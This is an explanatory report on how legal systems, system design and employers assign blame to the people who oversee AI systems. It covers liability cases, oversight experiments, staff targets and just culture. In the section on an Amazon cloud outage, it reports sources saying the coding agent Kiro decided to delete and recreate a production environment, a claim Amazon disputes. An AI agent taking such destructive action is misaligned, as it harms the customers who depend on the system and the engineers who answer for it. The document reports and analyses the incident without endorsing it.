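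Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, Angulo and Benavides's estate answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla's marketing misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car's defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

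The court could also keep the verdict and reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages are $200 million, or 4.7 times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, so a limit based on that share would reduce them to $127.8 million and Tesla's total to $170.4 million. The limit would have no effect if the court used the full compensation instead, because $200 million is only about 1.6 times that amount.

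### Colorado and California

A new Colorado law includes a rule for dividing fault between designers and deployers. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader AI law from 2024, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits.

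The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers lawsuits for illegal discrimination in which an AI system materially influenced the decision. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The rule does not mention the employee who reviewed the decision, so courts cannot assign her a share of liability under it.

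Colorado law also limits how companies can shift liability by contract. Suppose a court finds a lender 70 per cent at fault for a discriminatory loan refusal and the software company 30 per cent. Their contract might require the lender to cover all the software company's losses. Colorado voids such a clause where it protects a company from the results of its own acts, although either company can still buy insurance. Without this rule, a powerful designer could pass the whole cost of its share to the deployer.

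Colorado also gives people a right to ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the output. A doctor who signs a refusal without opening the patient's file would fail this standard.

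Yet the right is unlikely to help a patient in that situation. The law treats insurers as compliant if a separate state insurance statute applies to them. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, from most of its provisions, except in employment decisions. Nobody can sue for a breach of the review right, which the state attorney general enforces. Companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected.

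California's rule is much shorter and covers all kinds of harm. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system have been unable to argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a way to ensure accountability when AI hurts people.

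This stops a designer from blaming its own product, which no court can punish, but it doesn't necessarily protect the overseer. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A software company can therefore still argue that the overseer should have stopped the AI.

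An overseer may also count as someone who "used" the system and so lose the same defence. She could still argue that she had no way to foresee the error or that her employer gave her too little time to catch it. California separately requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, so an employed overseer has more protection than she would under the AI rule alone.

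### One crash in three legal systems

Suppose a delivery company owns a van that can drive itself on motorways. The van reaches roadworks it can't handle and signals the employee in the driver's seat to take over. She is slow to react, and the van hits a stranded motorist before the time allowed for taking over has run out. The motorist loses 1 million in the local currency. A court would put 50 per cent of the fault on the employee, 20 per cent on her employer for long shifts and poor training, and 30 per cent on the van's manufacturer for a late alert.

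The American column assumes a state with several liability and no special statute for automated vehicles. The EU column is based on the new Product Liability Directive. The British column assumes the government has authorised the van and fully implemented the 2024 Act.

| | American state | EU country | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the motorist | The employer pays 700,000 and the manufacturer 300,000 | The manufacturer owes the full 1 million if the van was defective; motor insurance may pay first | The van's insurer pays, and can then claim from the manufacturer |
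| What the motorist must prove | Carelessness by the employee or employer, a defect in the van, and that each contributed to the injury | A defect, an injury and a link between them, with help from presumptions | That the van caused the accident while driving itself |
| Who can face prosecution | The employee, and possibly the companies | National law decides | The companies in some circumstances, but not the employee for the van's driving |

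The British insurance rule comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under this rule, the motorist does not have to prove who was careless or which part of the software failed. The insurer has to deal with those questions afterwards, and it has more money and expertise to question a manufacturer.

In the American state, the motorist gets the full amount only because the driver's employer is liable for her fault. If the driver were self-employed and had no money or insurance, the motorist might collect just 500,000 from the two companies. The risk of such a shortfall is much lower under the EU directive, because the manufacturer owes the whole sum regardless of the driver's mistake.

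The handoff matters most in criminal prosecution. If the British employee had not responded before the time ran out and the van had hit the motorist a second later, prosecutors could have treated her as the driver. An American prosecutor could charge her in either case, although she would have a defence if no careful person could have reacted sooner. Companies can also face criminal charges, as the conviction of Air France and Airbus in France shows, but in Tempe prosecutors charged only the operator.

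The results would be different if an AI system wrongly recommended rejecting a loan and an employee approved the rejection. The applicant would have lost only money, so the EU's Product Liability Directive would not apply, and they would need to use discrimination, data protection or consumer law. In Colorado, a court that found discrimination would split the fault between the lender and the developer. Criminal charges would be unlikely anywhere unless somebody had lied.

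### Can the overseer's protections be used against her?

A lawyer who wants to blame an overseer could also use Article 14's list of what overseers should be able to do. The lawyer could ask the overseer whether she understood the system's limits, whether she knew about automation bias and why she did not press the stop button. If the hospital had trained her on each point, every answer would make her look more careless. Colorado's definition makes blaming the reviewer even easier, because it describes how she herself should behave.

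Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's law puts its oversight duties on an employed overseer. Article 14 of the EU Act requires the designer to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable people and support them. If a Colorado reviewer defaults to the system's output, the deployer has failed to provide meaningful review. A regulator could not fine the reviewer for missing an error.

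That reply is right about the AI Act and the Colorado law, but an overseer can also face a negligence claim, a disciplinary hearing or a prosecution. In those proceedings, a court or employer may use the same list as evidence of what a careful overseer would have done. Employers also control much of the paperwork. Years later, they can easily produce a training certificate but may no longer have a record of how many cases were waiting that afternoon.

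The overseer can use the list too. She had no real authority if her employer punished people for overriding the system, and she could not interpret the output properly if the designer hid the system's confidence score. Before these laws, she would have needed an expert to argue that a reasonable company would have done better, but now she can point to a written duty. Whether this outweighs the risk will depend on what courts count as "necessary support", and no court can rule on that under Article 26 until the duty applies in December 2027.

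## How do the overseer's role and the system's design change responsibility?

Laws can demand effective oversight, but designers and deployers decide what the overseer sees, how long she has to act and which controls she can use. Their decisions affect how much harm she can prevent, how responsible she feels and how much other people blame her. A single design change can affect these differently. For example, a warning that appears too late to act on gives the overseer no more control, but it may make her look more careless afterwards because the log records the warning.

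Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish what a person would contribute by using an automated aid as well as possible, what they actually contribute, and what they believe they contribute. The first measure uses the model in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which argues that a person's contribution depends on the system's configuration and reliability. Before an overseer starts work, then, the designer has already partly determined how much she can contribute.

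### Ten flights with a delivery drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues tested the effect of giving people fewer choices when they supervise a drone. Each of 274 online volunteers watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying itself. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem such as a low battery, strong wind or a nearby obstacle. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the volunteer had up to seven seconds to pick one.

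A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left different groups of volunteers with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. The volunteers then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were for that crash.

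People with one permitted action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. How responsible people felt did not reliably differ between the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not reliably differ between the groups, so there is no sign that people who felt less responsible blamed the developer more. Nobody rated the deployer. The paper's summary also reports no change in ratings of the AI, but its detailed results include a reliable difference between the groups with one action and six.

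In the first nine flights, people who had only one available action were faster and more accurate than everyone else, which is unsurprising because their only button was the correct one. Overall accuracy did not reliably differ among the groups with two, four and six actions.

This creates a dilemma for designers. Leaving the overseer only one action prevents more crashes as long as the AI is right, but she only carries out the AI's choice. That defeats the purpose if the deployer appointed her so that a human would be responsible. Leaving her two or more actions preserves her sense of responsibility, but in this experiment cutting six actions to two did not reliably improve safety. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required where safety improves only once the human has nothing left to decide.

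The AI's perfect record makes the dilemma look more severe than it would be in practice. If an AI picked the right action 90 per cent of the time, a person limited to its choice could save the drone in at most 90 per cent of flights. A person who could choose from all six actions might correct some of the AI's mistakes. The experiment can't show how many, because the AI made none in the nine flights that counted towards accuracy.

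The responsibility ratings have a different problem, because they concern a flight in which no action could save the drone. All four groups had equally little control over the crash, yet people with two or more actions felt more responsible than people with one. Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the choice in that flight only looked meaningful. The earlier flights, in which one option had always worked, may have shaped how people felt about the last one. Either way, a designer might make overseers feel responsible by giving them several useless options, and Faas and colleagues warn that some designers may be tempted to do so.

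*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports further results from the same experiment. People with one action felt less free to make their own decisions than people with two or six, and the gap grew during the session. They also found the work less meaningful. Among people with at least two actions, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy on a seven-point scale. Feeling autonomous may have improved their accuracy, but they learned after each flight whether the drone had survived, so doing well may instead have made them feel more autonomous.

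### What an overseer needs to be effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk effectively:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out;
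- fitting intentions, the will to use these abilities to reduce risk.

Under this definition, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may meet all three and use the position to reject good applicants. That person is responsible but is not an effective overseer. Self-control also depends on the job. If the work is so dull that a normal person cannot keep paying attention, the overseer lacks self-control in this sense, even if she is trying hard.

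Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because the answer differs between a factory robot and an admissions tool. Their account is a good guide to what a designer should check, but it is less useful in a dispute over whether a particular overseer had enough of either.

A simple calculation shows why an overseer needs several of these things at once. The share of an AI's errors that she prevents is

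P(notices) × P(acts in time | notices) × P(action works | acts in time).

Suppose a reviewer notices 80 per cent of errors, acts in time on half of those, and succeeds in 90 per cent of her interventions. She prevents 36 per cent of the errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9), or none if the stop button is broken. A display that made every error obvious would raise the 36 per cent only to 45, while enough time to act on every error she noticed would raise it to 72.

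Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option because it only seems to give the overseer influence. They distinguish this from an option that works but is unattractive. For example, a worker who can halt a production line has real control even if halting it is expensive.

Faas and colleagues apply the idea to a person who can only approve the AI's recommendation or do nothing. In the drone experiment, they call this a pseudo-choice because doing nothing could not save the drone. The table compares this choice with the one a person faces when a coding agent asks permission to run a command.

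| | The AI's proposal is right | The AI's proposal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drone: approve | Drone survives | Drone crashes |
| Drone: do nothing | Drone crashes | Drone crashes |
| Coding agent: approve | Work continues | Command does damage |
| Coding agent: refuse | Work is delayed | No damage |

The drone's overseer can never correct the AI. She should approve when the AI is right, and when it is wrong the drone crashes whether she approves or refuses. The programmer can also only approve or refuse, but refusing a dangerous command prevents the damage. A designer could give the drone's overseer a real choice by adding a safe fallback, such as making the drone hover when she refuses.

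Volunteers rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting them all could not help. But people with six actions, who had five alternatives to the AI's best option, also rarely rejected them all, so the low rate is weak evidence for this explanation.

### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes two experiments on how outsiders judge an overseer, whereas the drone volunteers judged themselves. Volunteers read about a hospital AI system that sorted patients by urgency. It wrongly gave low priority to one patient, who died a preventable death. The volunteers rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that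 commissioned it.

The first experiment had 260 participants and three versions of the nurse's role: in the loop, on the loop, and out of the loop. In the last version, the hospital had effectively handed control to the AI.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider decisive, and at least one person must understand its abilities, limits and likely effects.

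| Party | In the loop compared with on the loop | Either compared with out of the loop | Conditions for meaningful control met or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | About the same | About the same | No reliable difference |
| Nurse | Very similar | Very large difference | No reliable difference |
| IT staff (designers) | Very similar | Medium to large difference | Reliable difference |
| Hospital board | Very similar | Medium to large difference | Reliable difference |

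Volunteers rated the nurse differently in the out-of-the-loop version than in each of the others, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. For the IT staff and the board, the differences were above 0.73. The abstract gives the size of these differences but not their direction. Volunteers presumably held the nurse less responsible when she was out of the loop, but they could have rated the IT staff and the board either higher or lower.

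The similar ratings for the first two roles are a problem for overseers because the roles can give them very different amounts of control. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare an approval requirement to a gate and a veto window to a switch. When a nurse is too busy to look at a case, only the approval requirement stops the AI's decision from taking effect. A hospital could therefore change her role from approving decisions to watching them, which would reduce her control on busy days but leave her with about as much blame.

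Approval isn't always the better arrangement. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer who watches with enough preparation and the ability to intervene may protect people better than one who approves everything without judgement, which provides no real oversight.

In the second experiment, poor design increased the blame on the IT staff and the board but did not reduce the nurse's. These effects were fairly small, as whether the system met the conditions accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after allowing for the nurse's role.

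This result helps to interpret the hacking stories, in which people blamed the user less once a negligent developer appeared. That may have been only because the story then had more parties. The hospital stories always had the same four parties, and the designers' failings did not excuse the nurse. An overseer may therefore still be blamed even when everyone agrees that the system was badly designed.

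### Time before an action takes effect

A veto helps only if the overseer has enough time to use it. In the drone experiment, people with one permitted action took about four seconds to choose it in the first flight and about three in later ones, even though they had already had ten seconds of warning and had no alternatives to compare. A one-second veto window would have been too short for most of them.

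The delay between a decision and its effects matters as much as how often someone reviews the decisions. If a bank holds the day's loan refusals until a reviewer has seen them, she can stop a wrong one. If the bank sends the refusals immediately and she reads the log in the evening, she can only help improve later decisions. Baum and Laux note that a person can still control something as fast as emergency braking by adjusting in advance when the brakes should engage.

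Avery's volunteers also tended to blame the driver less when the crash came soon after the handoff. He did not test a veto window, so it is unclear whether mock jurors would excuse a reviewer who had five seconds to stop a payment, or would blame the reviewer for not using a working veto button, regardless of the time limit.

### The evidence on the screen

Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act includes interpreting a system's output in its list of overseers' abilities but does not mention the system's input. An overseer often needs both, because someone who sees only a recommendation, like the Cigna doctors who never opened the patient's file, has little basis for rejecting it.

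Explanations of the AI's reasoning may also help, but *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) questions whether they give patients meaningful control over medical algorithms or only make the patients look responsible. It cites research in which even people with a background in AI misused explanations. An explanation that an overseer can't use doesn't help her catch errors, but a lawyer can later ask why she ignored it.

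Designers can also choose when to show the AI's output, and Sterz and colleagues suggest waiting until the overseer has formed her own view. Experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps people catch errors, but in the brain scan study that Penn State describes, an extra reading before the AI's result reduced blame.

Bernstein told AJMC that reading scans twice takes longer. If a hospital introduces the second reading without reducing the number of scans, radiologists will have less time for each reading. The second reading could then protect them in court but make them worse at finding bleeds.

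### The effort of overriding

Many systems could let an overseer approve an output with one click but require a written report to override it. Sterz and colleagues expect some overseers to let a doubtful output stand because they fear they could not justify rejecting it. For a reviewer with 72 seconds per case, a five-minute report also takes up the time for about four other cases.

If an overseer must give a reason to override the system but not to approve its decision, overriding takes more effort. The override button still works, so after an accident an investigator may conclude that she had full control and chose not to use it. Requiring a short reason for approvals as well would make the two choices more equal, though it would slow down every case.

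Sterz and colleagues did not test the hypothesis that reporting affects overrides. An employer could test it by giving some reviewers a long override form and others a short one, then comparing how many planted errors each group corrected. Making overrides too easy is also risky, because a bored overseer may reject correct outputs just to feel needed.

### Who can stop the system

A second person with the power to stop a system adds the most control when the two people judge independently. If each independently catches 60 per cent of errors, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If both start from the AI's answer, they will probably miss many of the same errors, so the second person will add less.

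An overseer can't easily be independent when she also has to use the system for her own work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. If she can correct it only by inviting candidates who look weaker, her two duties conflict.

Baum and Laux propose dividing oversight into layers, so that one person monitors individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many of them, and a third checks that the organisation follows the rules. The second person might notice that an AI has started rejecting too many applicants from one area, which nobody could see from a single case.

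Layers of oversight could also spread blame more fairly, because investigators would have to ask what the people above the frontline overseer knew. The hospital experiment gives some reason for doubt, since poor design higher up did not reduce the nurse's share of the blame. But the experiment did not vary how many people could stop the AI, so it doesn't settle the question.

### What the log records

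*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a reviewer who handled 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, or one every 96 seconds over an eight-hour day, and approved freezes that later proved to be a problem. A log that records only her name and the word "approved" makes each approval look like a considered decision. The book treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and says that relying on such a reviewer means designing "for blame rather than for control". The mistake arose earlier, when the agent planned its action using something it had inferred, and the book argues that the designers should have fixed it at that stage.

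An overseer can be judged more fairly if the log includes the number of cases waiting and the time spent on each. Showing how often the AI is wrong can also help. In Bernstein's earlier radiology study, mock jurors sided with the patient about half the time when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. According to Brown University, this fell to one-third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. To produce that figure, somebody has to follow up patients whom the AI marked as clear.

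Some overseers work only from logs. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and each had to give feedback on at least five a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference.

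The researchers changed the interface for the last few weeks. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and the team did use it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it changed what students saw. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface could have resolved this doubt, because the tutors needed a process that turned their feedback into changes in the system.

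## How do employers and AI companies shape who is blamed?

By the end of their study, the statistics tutors had a better screen, but the lecturer still decided whether their feedback changed anything. Employers make many decisions of this kind, including what counts as good work for an overseer and how safe it is for her to admit a mistake. When a failure becomes public, the company that built or deployed the system often gives its own explanation of who was at fault.

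### Targets that punish disagreement

NaviHealth manages nursing-home stays for American health insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. According to The Hospitalist's summary of a lawsuit over the software, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and produces a target discharge date. NaviHealth's case managers follow patients through their stay, and its doctors review whether the insurer should keep paying.

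People in both jobs could notice that a patient needed longer than the software had estimated, but the health news site STAT found that naviHealth had made it risky to act on this. In 2022 the company told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the estimated length, and in 2023 it cut the margin to 1 per cent, according to an AI Incident Database article on STAT's documents. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. Even when staff argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024).

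STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe one woman whose stay the software estimated at 16.6 days. Two days before she was refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. For a stay of that length, a 3 per cent margin is about 12 hours and a 1 per cent margin is about four hours.

STAT's summary of its series for the Online Journalism Awards calls the 1 per cent figure an overall target, so managers may have averaged it across patients. That would allow an occasional long stay, but not many. Suppose the software's estimates average 16.6 days and are four days too short for one patient in ten, but right for the rest. A case manager who corrected every mistake and changed nothing else would lengthen the average stay by 0.4 days, or 2.4 per cent, which would meet the 2022 target but miss the 2023 one. To stay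 within 1 per cent, she could correct only about four in ten of the mistakes, unless she sent other patients home too early.

A target like this measures agreement with the AI, but an overseer is useful only when she disagrees with it for good reason. An employer that wanted independent checks could instead score overseers on how many planted errors they catch.

The target may have had a legitimate purpose. Nursing homes that charge by the day have a reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and without a common standard, similar patients may get very different stays depending on who manages their case. But keeping stays within a fixed margin of one estimate also removes differences that the patients' health would justify, and according to the Association of Health Care Journalists, the target made no allowance for them.

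*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), the complaint that opened the lawsuit, makes the same accusation in stronger terms. The unproven allegation is that the companies "intentionally limit their employees' discretion" by setting targets within 1 per cent of the estimate.

NaviHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. A spokesman told KFF Health News that nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions, that it helps patients and nursing homes plan for discharge, and that its predictions "are estimates only". The spokesman's statement can be literally true even if STAT's reporting is right, because employees, not the software, refused payment or supplied the assessments behind a refusal. Their employer had told them how far they could depart from the estimate.

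If a patient is harmed after leaving too early, the file will show that a doctor reviewed the case. An investigator who looks only at the file could reasonably ask why the doctor did not reject the estimate. The staff targets are part of the answer, but they are in other documents, and the public knows about them because employees talked to reporters.

### Whom business leaders would hold responsible

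Few companies seem to have settled who answers for an AI system's mistakes before one happens. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents an annual survey in which the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10 per cent named the vendor, and about 10 per cent were unsure.

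So roughly three-quarters of the leaders did not choose the person closest to the error. This is weak evidence against a general habit of blaming the overseer, because the question described no particular accident and nobody had been hurt. It is better evidence that leaders disagree about who is to blame. If a colleague's agent sent false invoices, leaders from the same company could easily give different answers.

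The disagreement matters more because most of these companies leave the final decision to an identifiable person, who may not know whether approving the AI's work also makes them answerable for its errors. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of the study, reports that 48 per cent of the managers let AI do the work but require a person's approval before it takes effect. Another 35 per cent use AI for suggestions and drafts, and the other 17 per cent let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks.

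Senior people increasingly do this checking themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’*, reports that 72 per cent of the managers and executives said their focus had shifted from producing work to managing what AI produces. The figure was 63 per cent for managers and directors and 82 per cent for vice-presidents and above. Prasanna Tambe, one of the study's leaders, said that checking an agent's work gets more complicated when the work crosses several departments. His colleague Jeremy Korst said that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often answer that they have never thought about it.

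A survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, produced a different ranking. It asked who is to blame when an AI system harms the organisation. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports that 28 per cent chose the board or an executive, 20 per cent did not know, and 18 per cent chose the head of information or technology. The business owner and the head of information security each got 13 per cent. Another 4 per cent said nobody was responsible, and only 2 per cent chose the vendor.

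The answers that Accounting Today lists do not include the employee who used or checked the system. In the Wharton survey, the five reported answers account for nearly all respondents, so few, if any, could have chosen the board. As in the experiments on blame, the result depends on which parties respondents can choose, so the two surveys cannot show whether leaders prefer to blame junior or senior people.

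In both surveys, few people would hold the vendor responsible. A sensible reason for this is that the company using an agent decides what the agent may do and which data it can reach. But respondents may also have been thinking about whom they could discipline or sue, and disciplining an employee is easier than suing a large software company.

Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, describes a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34 per cent of top executives and 53 per cent of board members said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI. An overseer who thinks her workload is unsafe may not be able to find out who could reduce it.

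### How Amazon explained a cloud outage

In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI system had played a part. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

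Amazon disputed this within a day. A spokesperson told CRN that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The company told The Stack that an engineer had been working with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it differently.

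Amazon's explanation has some merit. An agent can only delete what its permissions let it reach, so narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro decided. Amazon also said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that no person had. The broad permissions made the deletion possible but, if the Financial Times's sources are right, the outage also required Kiro's decision to delete.

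The word "user" is also ambiguous. It suggests the engineer at the keyboard, but someone else may have set the permissions too broadly, and Amazon's managers were responsible for having a process that caught such mistakes. Newspaper readers in 1979 faced a similar ambiguity when the "human failures" at Three Mile Island turned out to include failures by executives and regulators.

It is also unclear what the engineer did wrong. If Kiro asked permission to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, the engineer failed to check the request properly, as did most of Anthropic's testers when a dangerous command appeared among routine ones. If somebody had configured Kiro to act without asking, nobody reviewed the deletion beforehand. "User error" could describe both cases, but the first would concern one person's attention, while the second might concern a decision about how a whole team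 should work.

Amazon's remedy is a better indication of where the weakness was. The company told The Stack that it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning that a colleague must check before anyone gets access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access for agents. If an outage shows that a second check is needed, the lack of one was as much the organisation's failing as the engineer's.

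Amazon had several interests in how people understood the outage. It had designed, sold and deployed Kiro, and it employed the engineer. Gizmodo reports that Amazon had pressed its engineers to use Kiro instead of rival tools that some of them preferred. By January 2026, 70 per cent of Amazon's engineers had used Kiro, according to Docker, a software company that sells its own products to people who run agents. In the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers said that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. No evidence links the job cuts to this outage, but investigators would have had to ask about both the pressure to use Kiro and the number of people left to check its work.

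Amazon also disputed the scale of the event. According to TechTarget, it said there had been a single outage, affecting one service in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times had reported a second incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Docker quotes Amazon as calling this claim "entirely false", but in the later Financial Times article, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The two replies are consistent only if Amazon was denying an AWS outage and not the incident itself.

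Elish argued that blaming operators can protect a technology's reputation, but the three accidents showed little sign of this. Amazon's statement is a clearer attempt, because the company blamed a user's error and said its AI product was not at fault in the same sentence. The attempt had limited success, as Engadget's headline still attributed the outage to the AI tools.

An explanation can also go no further than the user's mistake when the company has no AI product to defend. A vice-president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, described two American cases that Entrepreneur repeats. At a large retailer, an employee used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. At an electronics company, a marketing employee's mistake in a prompt put a flagship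 device on sale at an 85 per cent discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

In both accounts an employee wrote a bad instruction. But the retailer's system was sending at least 50 messages a minute, so nobody could have read them all before they went out. The accounts don't identify who allowed it to contact thousands of customers without first sending a small batch for review, or who let the other system publish an 85 per cent discount without asking for approval. A firm that sells employee monitoring also has a commercial reason to tell stories about employees' mistakes.

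### Passing on the duty to check

Software companies commonly make customers responsible for how a product is set up and used, as Amazon did when it said that users have to configure what Kiro may do. AI companies' contracts usually require the customer to check outputs. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability, "including using human review as appropriate", before using or sharing it. Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 made customers responsible for deciding whether an output suited their purpose and where a person should review it.

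The AI company has a reasonable argument for such terms. It cannot know whether a customer will use a summary to plan a holiday or to decide on a loan, and only the customer can see the facts that would reveal a mistake. Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data company Archive360, takes this position in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, saying that the organisation deploying an agent must be accountable for its use. The provider may share responsibility for a defect, but a company can't connect an agent to its own systems and then blame the provider when something goes wrong.

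The customer can then pass the duty to its staff. The Tribune's *Only 6% of companies see significant financial gains from AI* describes a McKinsey report that cites a large life sciences company as an example of clear guidelines. Under the company's policy, AI should support people's work without replacing their expertise or oversight, and employees remain accountable for work they do with AI.

The designer requires review "as appropriate" without setting a workload, and the deployer makes employees accountable but may give them too little time to check. Each step is defensible, but together they can place the whole duty on the person with the least power to meet it. Employees would have some control to match their accountability if the policy gave them the right to refuse work they had no time to check.

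These documents do not settle who pays an injured person. A contract between OpenAI and a hospital doesn't bind a patient, who can still sue either under the ordinary liability rules. Within a company, however, a staff policy can determine who is disciplined, and an employee who has signed it will find it hard to argue that checking was somebody else's job.

### Just culture

Airlines and hospitals have spent decades deciding when to punish staff for mistakes. Many have adopted a policy called just culture, which limits when staff are punished so that they will report what went wrong. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, set out a version for hospitals in 2001. It says managers should console someone who made an honest error, coach someone who has slipped into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

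Suppose a reviewer approves a scan on which the AI has missed a tumour. If she studied it carefully and saw nothing, she made an honest error. If she had stopped opening scans that the AI rated as low risk, because everyone on the ward did the same to keep up, she had a risky habit. If she approved the whole queue unread to watch a film, she was reckless. The patient's injury is the same in all three cases and doesn't affect the category, so just culture partly protects against outcome bias. An employer can strengthen that protection by hiding the outcome from whoever classifies the conduct.

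Aviation's reporting systems use this approach. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not if it involved an accident or a crime. A 2014 EU regulation protects front-line staff from punishment for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

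The main argument for just culture is the practical one that people are less likely to report their mistakes if they expect to be punished. Often the person who made a mistake is the only one who knows about it, especially if nobody was hurt. An overseer who realises an hour later that she approved a wrong output will probably keep quiet if she expects to lose her job, and her employer will think the AI errs less often than it does.

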